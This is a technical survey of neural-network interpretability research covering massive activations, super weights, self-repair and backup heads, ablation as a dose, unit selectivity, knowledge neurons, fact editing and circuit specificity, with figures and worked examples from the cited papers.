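In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues identified the MLP neurons that produce massive activations in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had one to three such neurons, all in a single early layer. LLaMA-3.2-1B had one, neuron 1417, and LLaMA-2-7B had two, neurons 7890 and 10411, all in the second layer.

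These neurons respond strongly to one entry of the normalised stream that enters their MLP block. At the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, that entry (number 894) is about 8.8, and all others are below 2 in magnitude. A neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums that both grow with this entry, so at large values doubling the entry roughly quadruples the activation. The neuron's outgoing vector writes the result mainly to a few entries of the residual stream, which reach about 400.

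Mao and colleagues also set entry 894 to different values at the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The token received 89 percent of the attention at the entry's normal value of 8.8 and at every value tested down to −2.5, but about 46 percent at −7.5 and below. Setting the entry to zero would therefore have shown no effect on the attention sink. The result also suggests that other entries can sustain the sink when this one is small, so entry 894 may not control the process as completely as Mao and colleagues propose.

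In mixture-of-experts models, whole MLP blocks can play a similar role. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes the model produce repetitive, uninformative text, and links these experts to massive activations.

### Super weights

Removing even a single outgoing weight can cause this damage. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero and compared the result with removing the 7,000 largest other weights in the model.

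| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight connects neuron 7003 in an early layer to entry 3968 of the residual stream, where it produces a massive activation. Removing the weight reduces that activation by 75 percent. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 to entry 2533. Mao and colleagues later identified the same neuron as a source of massive activations, and Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations in the same entry.

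Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The rest of the damage must reach the output in some other way. The weight may also matter at other positions in the text, since it multiplies the neuron's activation at every token.

Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards very common tokens. In Llama-7B, the probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, while the model without the super weight ranked "the" first, at 9 percent. Removing an entropy neuron has a much narrower effect and leaves the top prediction almost unchanged.

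Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (July 2026) repeated the removal in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In five models, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, between one and six per model, and all five collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the matrices that hold the neurons' outgoing vectors, with no measurable effect. Weight size did not predict the damage even between models. The harmless weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were as large as 1.20, while the largest in OLMo-1B were only about 0.83.

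Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are not universal. Their results show that a weight's size alone doesn't identify a super weight, but not that the five unaffected models have none. Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for a spike in a neuron's activation together with a spike in the output of its MLP block, a method Subramanian and colleagues did not use on those five models. Two of the five were LLaMA-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mao and colleagues found neurons that produce massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B and in the base Qwen2.5-1.5B, so those neurons would be natural places to look again.

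In the replication, the measured damage also depended on the choice of output. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The model could no longer predict ordinary text, but it could still often rank the right answer above three alternatives.

Gradients are likely to underrate the neurons behind massive activations, even though they include effects through later layers. In the example with entries of 2,557 and −1,507, halving both leaves them at 55 and −32 after normalisation, because the divisor halves too. The output therefore responds very little to small changes in their size, which is saturation, as in the capped example. Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Increasing a super weight by up to three times improved accuracy slightly at best, while removing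 it ruined the model.

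## Does removal understate importance when other parts compensate?

A neuron can add a lot to the output and still cost little to remove, because later heads and neurons recompute their own outputs once it is gone. When their changes make up for part of the loss, researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct contribution

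Suppose an attention head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head removes that contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The same amount of self-repair can arise in two different ways. A later neuron may counteract the first one in the intact network and stop when the first one is removed. Or it may contribute nothing until the first neuron is removed, and then take over its function.

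| | Standing opposition | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's direct contribution | 10 | 10 |
| Later neuron's contribution, intact network | −7 | 0 |
| Later neuron's contribution, first neuron removed | 0 | 7 |
| Output, intact network | 3 | 10 |
| Output, first neuron removed | 0 | 7 |
| Cost of removing the first neuron | 3 | 3 |

Self-repair is 7 in both cases. With standing opposition, the output was only 3 before removal, so the removal effect of 3 is the first neuron's true net effect, and its direct contribution overstates what it did for the output. With a dormant backup, the first neuron produced the whole output of 10, so the removal effect understates its contribution. Whether removal understates a neuron's importance in a real network therefore depends on which arrangement the network has.

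### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case comes from a task where GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives a gift. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three attention heads, which they call name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". In the same circuit, they also found two "negative name movers", which lower the right name's logit in the intact model.

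Dropout isn't necessary for compensation. Wang and colleagues suspected that it had trained GPT-2 to cope with missing parts, but in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. ablated whole attention and MLP layers on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct contribution alone, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it did less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. They named this compensation after the mythical Hydra, which grows new heads when one is cut off.

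Late MLP layers also compensated for the loss of an attention layer. They lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and lowered it less after the attention layer was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

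Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount for a given head varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution hardly predicted the effect of ablation.

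Part of the repair came from normalisation. If *S* is the final divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct contribution

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so *S*/*S*′ is slightly larger than 1. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

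Another part of the self-repair came from a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block could often offset a tenth of a head's contribution. Many of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, like the late MLP layers in Chinchilla. The neurons involved also changed with the prompt. For a particular head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

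### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single explanation, in which later units respond to an earlier component's signal at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone ablates that component. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, which isn't enough to reveal a rate, so they varied the signal's strength in steps.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Let *a* be a neuron's activation on one statement, *a*′ its activation on the partner, and *m* the midpoint between them. Setting the activation to a new value *v* then gives the neuron a dose of

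λ = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the opposite answer. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, doses of 1, 0 and −1 on the true statement give activations of 6, 4 and 2.

| What replaces the activation of 6 | New value | Dose |
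|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1 |
| The average over some set of texts | 5 | 0.5 |
| The midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| The activation on the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

In this example, zero ablation reverses the signal at twice its normal strength instead of removing it, and mean ablation removes only half of it.

The dose also differs between pairs of statements, because the formula divides by each pair's difference in activation. When Ahmad and colleagues used the average over a balanced set of statements, the dose averaged close to zero but was as large as 5.1 for single pairs. Resampling from such a set gives a dose near 1 if the other statement has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite one, so it either changes the signal little or reverses it. Some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair may therefore come from doses the researchers didn't deliberately choose.

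One MLP neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the lead of the right answer's logits over the wrong answer's. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. The percentages come from a dose of −1, which inserts evidence for the wrong answer. If the lead changes linearly with the dose, neutralising the core would reduce the lead by about half as much, or 26 to 28 percent. That is still a large share for one or two neurons, because the effect of a typical neuron can be too small to measure.

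### A slope that exists before the ablation

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later units contributed to the verdict at each dose. They replaced a unit's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the core at the matching dose there too, and recorded how far the lead fell. The results followed a simple law:

contribution of the later unit = constant + slope × λ

The slope measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the unit, and the constant covers everything else. Units with a negative slope, called "counterweights", offset part of the core's signal, while units with a positive slope, called "relays", pass it on.

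For true statements, neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma has a constant of −0.33 and a slope of −0.73, so it contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core favours neither answer and +0.40 when the core's signal is reversed. According to the law, the neuron responds to the core in the same way in all three cases. A researcher who compared only the first and last might conclude that it had switched from opposing the right answer to supporting it to repair the damage.

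Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of all 81 units, 54 were MLP neurons and nearly all the others were parts of attention heads.

The measured contributions changed steadily as the dose fell, whereas a backup that switches on would stay at its resting level until the core's signal fell below some threshold. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 percent of a unit's range. Units whose trained incoming weights lined up with the core's outgoing vector also tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, though this alignment didn't predict whether a slope was positive or negative. On this evidence, compensation is the release of an opposing response that was there before the ablation.

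The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. A curve through the same three points predicted the half doses better than the line did, and beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off. The results therefore show a smooth and nearly straight response within the normal range of activations.

The study also covers only one main task, which has a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their outgoing vectors strongly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes only the selected units. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases they checked. This need not contradict the earlier estimate of 30 percent, because swapping one natural activation for another may barely change the length of the residual stream.

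There is also evidence that layers oppose each other in unaltered models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine between the two vectors averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles.

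When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they weakened the addition, the opposition fell almost in proportion. When they removed it entirely, the next layer sometimes added a vector pointing the same way as the missing one, mostly in early layers. They measured whole layers, not the effect on any particular logit. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, but researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2, so self-repair doesn't depend on the pattern.

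### Backups that look irrelevant in the intact network

*Conditional Co-Ablation* begins with dormant backups. It proves that some scores can't detect them, using an example that amounts to this formula:

output = 5 × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*]

Here *q* is 1 when the main component is in place and 0 when it is gone, and *b* is the backup's activation, which is 1. A third, irrelevant unit also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. While *q* is 1, changing *b* doesn't change the output, so the backup and the irrelevant unit both have a gradient of 0 and a removal effect of 0. Any score based only on a unit's own activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact network must therefore be the same for both. Once the main component is gone, removing the backup lowers the output from 5 to 0, while removing the irrelevant unit still has no effect.

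The method built on this proof measures twice how much removing each component changes the output, once with the main components in place and once with them removed, and ranks components by how much the effect grows. In the capped example, the effect of removing neuron 2 grows from 0 to 2 once neuron 1 is gone.

In GPT-2 small, the main components were the three name movers, and the task was to find the eight known backups among the other 141 heads. With the name movers removed, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for GradDrop, the best of the gradient-based scores from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the figure dropped to 40 percent. Holding the normalisation divisors fixed raised the original 94 percent to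 98 percent, so rescaling doesn't explain the method's success.

The method's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups. The comparison with GradDrop also makes the intact model look less informative than it is. Another score, which measured how closely each head's activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, reached 93 percent without removing anything, so these backups can be detected in the intact model. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores calculated for each unit on its own.

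The support is weaker beyond this circuit. In twelve tests involving four kinds of heads, the method's ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head carried out.

Applying the method to neurons would also take a lot of computation. At two ablations per candidate, Llama-3.1-8B's 459,000 neurons would require about 918,000 runs over a set of prompts, and someone would have to identify the main components first. A version that takes the difference between GradDrop scores before and after the removal found the backup heads almost as well. It needs only a few passes per layer, so it may be a more practical starting point for neurons.

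### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both papers use GPT-2's name movers as an example, but one attributes self-repair to opposition already present in the intact model and the other to dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the dose law, all with negative slopes, and five of these were known backups. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, while the slopes of the five backups added up to −0.31. Most of the compensation in this test therefore came from a head that already worked against the right name before the signal was changed.

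The results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also fit a slope. Removing the three name movers raised the known backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed. Since 0.57 is positive, the backups were already partly active before the removal and contributed to the right name on balance. If removal amounts to a dose of 0 and the intact model to a dose of 1, a constant of 1.68 and a slope of −1.11 produce both figures. A unit can thus offset part of the name movers' signal while still helping the right answer overall.

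Even the perfectly dormant backup in the proof can follow the law. Its contribution is 5 × (1 − *q*), or 5 − 5*q*, so its constant of 5 and slope of −5 cancel when the main component is fully in place (*q* = 1). A unit can therefore contribute nothing in the intact network and still respond to the first small loss of signal. The accounts would conflict only over a unit that doesn't respond to small losses but switches on after a large one, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't rule out such units.

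Two heads known as backups, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded in the test, even when the signal was fully reversed. But the third name mover was still in place, and the backups might respond only when all three name movers are missing. Weakening all three together in small steps would show whether any backup starts to respond only past a threshold.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also froze the known backup heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers. This lowered the right name's lead by about another 0.6 logits, which is good evidence that changes in these heads produce part of the repair. But the test can't distinguish the two accounts, because freezing a head also prevents it from reducing its opposition to the right name.

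### What the three views say about compensation

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component is irrelevant if others fully compensate for its removal, or important despite that compensation. The answer depends partly on how importance is defined. If it means direct contribution, the first neuron in the opening table scores 10 in both arrangements. That score is reasonable for the dormant backup, where the first neuron produced the whole output. It is harder to defend for standing opposition, because the first neuron also caused the later neuron to subtract 7.

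Contribution scores that include a neuron's effects on later neurons can account for compensation. If a later neuron opposes the first in proportion to the first's activation, activation times gradient gives the first neuron a score of 10 − 7 = 3, the same as its removal effect. A backup that takes over gradually gives the same result, since it contributes 7 less when the first neuron is fully active. A backup with a threshold doesn't respond to small changes in the first neuron, so the score stays at 10. If most compensation is roughly proportional to the first neuron's activation, activation times gradient should predict removal effects much better than direct contributions do.

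If importance is measured by how much removal changes the output, the first neuron scores 3 in both arrangements. That score is enough to decide whether to delete the neuron, but it doesn't show whether the neuron supplied all of an output of 10 or had most of its effect cancelled.

Removing both neurons together distinguishes the two cases, because it causes a drop of 3 with standing opposition and 10 with a dormant backup. The first neuron's Shapley value is 6.5 in both cases, but the later neuron's is −3.5 when it opposes the first and +3.5 when it is a backup. On the third view, the two cases therefore differ mainly in the later neuron's role.

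Partial compensation may do limited harm if the goal is only to find the most important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out after losing a large fraction of their measured effect, although borderline components may fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. However, McGrath and colleagues think that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, removal would understate importance most for the most important components.

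## Importance for which task?

Removing an important neuron may seem to have little effect even when the rest of the network doesn't compensate for the loss. The experimenter may have measured an output that the neuron hardly affects, or averaged over many inputs on which it does nothing. For example, if an image classifier is tested on equal numbers of images from 100 classes, removing a neuron that affects only images from one class can lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the classifier then gets every image in that class wrong.

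| | Change on its main class | Change on the other classes | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neuron A | −20 points | 0 | −0.2 points |
| Remove neuron B | −0.2 points | −0.2 points on each | −0.2 points |
| Remove neuron C | −20 points | +1 point on 20 of them | 0 |

Neurons A and B are equally important to overall accuracy, and C doesn't matter to it. But A and C are each 100 times as important to their main classes as B is to its own.

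### Response and effect

Researchers often choose neurons to study by what the neurons respond to. A neuron that is active only on pictures of cats looks like an important one for recognising cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They measured

selectivity = (*μ* − *ν*) / (*μ* + *ν*)

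where *μ* is a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and *ν* is its average on all the other classes. Averages of 9 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Averages of 0.09 and 0.01 also give a selectivity of 0.8, and the formula leaves out the outgoing weights, so a highly selective unit may contribute almost nothing to the network's output.

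Morcos and colleagues used three networks: a small one that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer one that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A unit was a single neuron in the first network and a whole channel in the other two. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

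In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective channels tended to do less damage than removing others. Depth may explain part of this, since selectivity rose with depth while removing channels from early layers did the most damage. But the negative relationship also appeared within the early layers, though not within the later ones. Selective channels were also no more important than others in the ImageNet network. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also detects units that carry a little information about many classes.

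### Damage to particular classes

All these tests measured performance averaged over every class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. A channel in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

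Each class had the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. The bed channel was not unusual, since more than half the channels in its layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. No single removal in the three layers examined caused an overall drop of as much as 1 point.

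Selectivity predicted more damage to the worst-hit class. It predicted less damage to overall accuracy, as in the earlier study. The total size of a channel's weights predicted both kinds of damage.

With 365 classes and 200 test photographs in each, the worst-hit class would show some drop in accuracy by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of channels, one mixture at a time, and found smaller drops in the worst-hit class, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect. They then used a simple classifier to predict which class a channel's removal would hurt most, based on the channel's selectivity for each class. The classifier was right for 38 percent of channels in networks it wasn't trained on, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most channels.

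*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

### Training networks with and without selective units

If several channels detect beds, redundancy could hide the importance of selectivity in both kinds of ablation test. Zhou and colleagues found that removing five channels chosen for their effect on a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference.

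Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided ablation by changing the training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − *α* × average selectivity

Training minimises the loss, so a positive *α* encourages selective channels and a negative *α* discourages them. Encouraging selectivity lowered test accuracy in every network, while discouraging it raised accuracy by over 2 percent in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, discouraging selectivity cut its average level by a factor of 2.5 with no drop in accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop of around 2 percent.

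Measuring one channel at a time would miss any selectivity that the networks kept in combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations they could find, and their results indicate that training had reduced selectivity there as well.

Selective channels may still matter in a network that has them, even though other networks can classify images well without them. A network trained to avoid selectivity may recognise bedrooms from many channels that each respond weakly to beds. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet had learned to use a bed channel, and its accuracy on bedrooms fell when that channel was removed. Similarly, language models can be trained without massive activations, but removing them from an existing model may still harm it.

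### Strongly and weakly activating inputs

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually look at the few inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They set the channels of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, to zero one at a time. For each of 50,000 images, they averaged the resulting changes in accuracy and loss, each as a fraction of the model's total. They ranked the images by how strongly each activated the channel and calculated the share of the channel's total effect that came from the top-ranked images.

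| Most activating images | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Stronger activation goes with a larger effect, and an image in the top 0.2 percent by activation has about eight times the average effect. But these images are so few that together they account for only 1.5 percent of the total effect. In the first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly over all images.

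The weaker activations may also serve a different purpose. One late channel responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at its top images would call it a snow channel and might not expect that removing it would affect how the network recognizes dogs.

The table probably makes the effect look more evenly spread than a measure of net damage would. Oikarinen and Weng add up absolute changes, so small gains and losses on thousands of unrelated images count even when they cancel out. Suppose removing a channel lowers the output by 10 units on each of 100 images, and on 10,000 others lowers it by 0.1 on half and raises it by 0.1 on the rest. The 100 images account for all of the net effect but only half of the absolute total.

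### Neurons said to hold a fact

Recalling a single fact might be the narrowest task for a language model. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that BERT base uses to fill the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored its MLP neurons at the position of the blank with integrated gradients, using the probability of the right answer as the output and zero as the baseline. For each fact, they tried several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the cut-off for each kind of fact so that two to five neurons per fact remained on average.

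In Dai and colleagues' formula, only one neuron moves from zero at a time, so its score equals the effect of removing it. A later test that sets the neuron to zero would therefore partly repeat the selection. But with 36,864 neurons, nine prompts and 20 steps, scoring neurons one at a time would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. They report an average of only 13.3 seconds, so they probably moved many neurons together. Each score would then be a share of a joint effect, and the later test would be more informative.

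They compared these "knowledge neurons" with neurons chosen in the same way but scored by activation alone.

| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right answer's probability when set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in that probability when doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Neurons in common between two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common between two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |

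Both methods identified about four neurons per fact. Those chosen by activation were often the same across facts because they were active on almost everything. Their average activation was 2.5 on sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact and 2.2 on random text, compared with 0.49 and −0.02 for the knowledge neurons. High activation was thus a poor guide to which neurons the model needed for a particular fact.

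Dai and colleagues also deleted the outgoing vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for a kind of fact. Doing this for people's places of birth roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on those facts and raised it by only 1 percent on others. For places of work, perplexity rose by 141 percent on those facts and 10 percent on others, so the effect was less specific.

A 29 percent fall in probability need not change the answer. If the probability of "Dublin" falls from 0.8 to 0.57, "Dublin" is still BERT's most probable answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that changing these neurons' activations shifted probabilities but had only a limited effect on which answer came first. As with entropy neurons, a neuron's importance here depends on whether one measures the probability or the answer.

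They also used the method on grammar, where there is no fact to store, and found one neuron in BERT shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing them changed the probabilities of singular and plural words. The method therefore finds neurons that affect word choice, whether or not that choice depends on a fact.

Niu and colleagues argue that knowledge should also carry over to other ways of expressing it. If someone edits a model to give Rome as Canada's capital, it should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. If it outputs that dentists treat toothaches, it should also output that they treat tooth pain. ROME, an editing method that rewrites one weight matrix in an MLP block, failed tests of both kinds. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use, not knowledge. Their objection applies more to the name "knowledge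 neurons" than to the measured effects, but it limits what those effects show, because a neuron that matters for one wording of a fact may not matter for another.

### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a component that is important for a fact is also the best place to change that fact. The experiments used whole MLP layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, not single neurons. They located facts with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the words that name the subject, restores the normal MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back.

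On a prompt asking which city the Space Needle is in, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, that would recover half of the loss, a tracing effect of 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME to make the model give a false answer instead, trying the edit at nine layers for 652 facts. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly less well where the tracing effect was larger, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

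These figures make the failure look more dramatic than it is. Edits at layer 6 achieved 99 percent of the possible change on average, and edits at every other layer except the last achieved more than 96 percent, so there was little variation between facts to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less in those tests, 58.5 percent on average, and adding the tracing effect still never explained more than another 3.2 percent.

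They suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. In that case, a layer may supply a fact without being the best place to change it, and a successful edit doesn't show that the layer supplied the fact before. This weakens one argument for knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues edited about four of them per fact and made BERT give a new answer in 34 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that editing these neurons can change the answer, but the suppression test is stronger evidence that BERT's original answer depended on them.

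### Necessity and specificity

Most evidence that a group of neurons matters for a task comes from removing it and testing the network on that same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also tests the network on the other tasks it covers. It studies five language models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, naming the recipient of a gift, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

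For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the study scores every MLP neuron with either integrated gradients or RelP and keeps the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consists of the neurons that make this list on at least half the prompts. The study builds circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks in the same way, and defines two measures:

necessity = (accuracy without a random group − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

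specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

The random group is the same size as the circuit and shares no units with it. If the model scores 80 percent intact, 70 percent without the random group and 30 percent without the circuit, the necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 50 points, so if removing each of the other five circuits lowers accuracy on the same task by 20 points on average, the specificity gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points.

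The table gives averages over all tasks and models. For mean ablation, the study averaged activations over altered prompts with different right answers.

| Circuits | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |
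| Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |

Under both kinds of ablation, removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons. When the circuits were made of heads and blocks, removing either task's circuit had nearly the same effect. Circuits of this kind share many MLP blocks, and a block can contain different neurons for different tasks. How much two tasks rely on the same parts of a model therefore depends on the size of the parts being compared.

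The necessary neurons also varied within a task. Of the top 10 percent of neurons on a typical prompt, only about 4 in 100 belonged to the task's circuit, compared with almost 90 in 100 for heads and blocks when both used integrated gradients. In the gift task, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A related test on Gemma 2 2B suggests why, though it used features, which are patterns of activity found by a sparse autoencoder, instead of neurons. Removing the features shared by many gift prompts did no harm, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name more than 100,000 times less likely. The shared features may represent the wording of the prompts, while the ones that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

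### Do different tasks need the same neurons?

The highest-scoring neurons mostly differ between unrelated tasks. Any two tasks' circuits shared at most 19 percent of their combined neurons, except the circuits for the two sets of science questions, which shared between 35 and 56 percent. This agrees with what Han and colleagues found for broader kinds of task, but Mishra could not separate importance for reasoning from importance in general.

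Neurons chosen for one task can still matter for others, though less. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own circuit eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and between 55 and 72 percent of it on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 percent.

These comparisons don't correct for circuit size, which varied widely. In the same model, the circuit for colour questions had about 6,900 neurons and the one for hard science questions only about 170. Disabling a large circuit may do more damage to its own task just because of its size. This bias works against the small hard science circuit, but disabling it still damaged performance on hard science questions more than disabling the other circuits did on average, which is good evidence that it is specific to that task.

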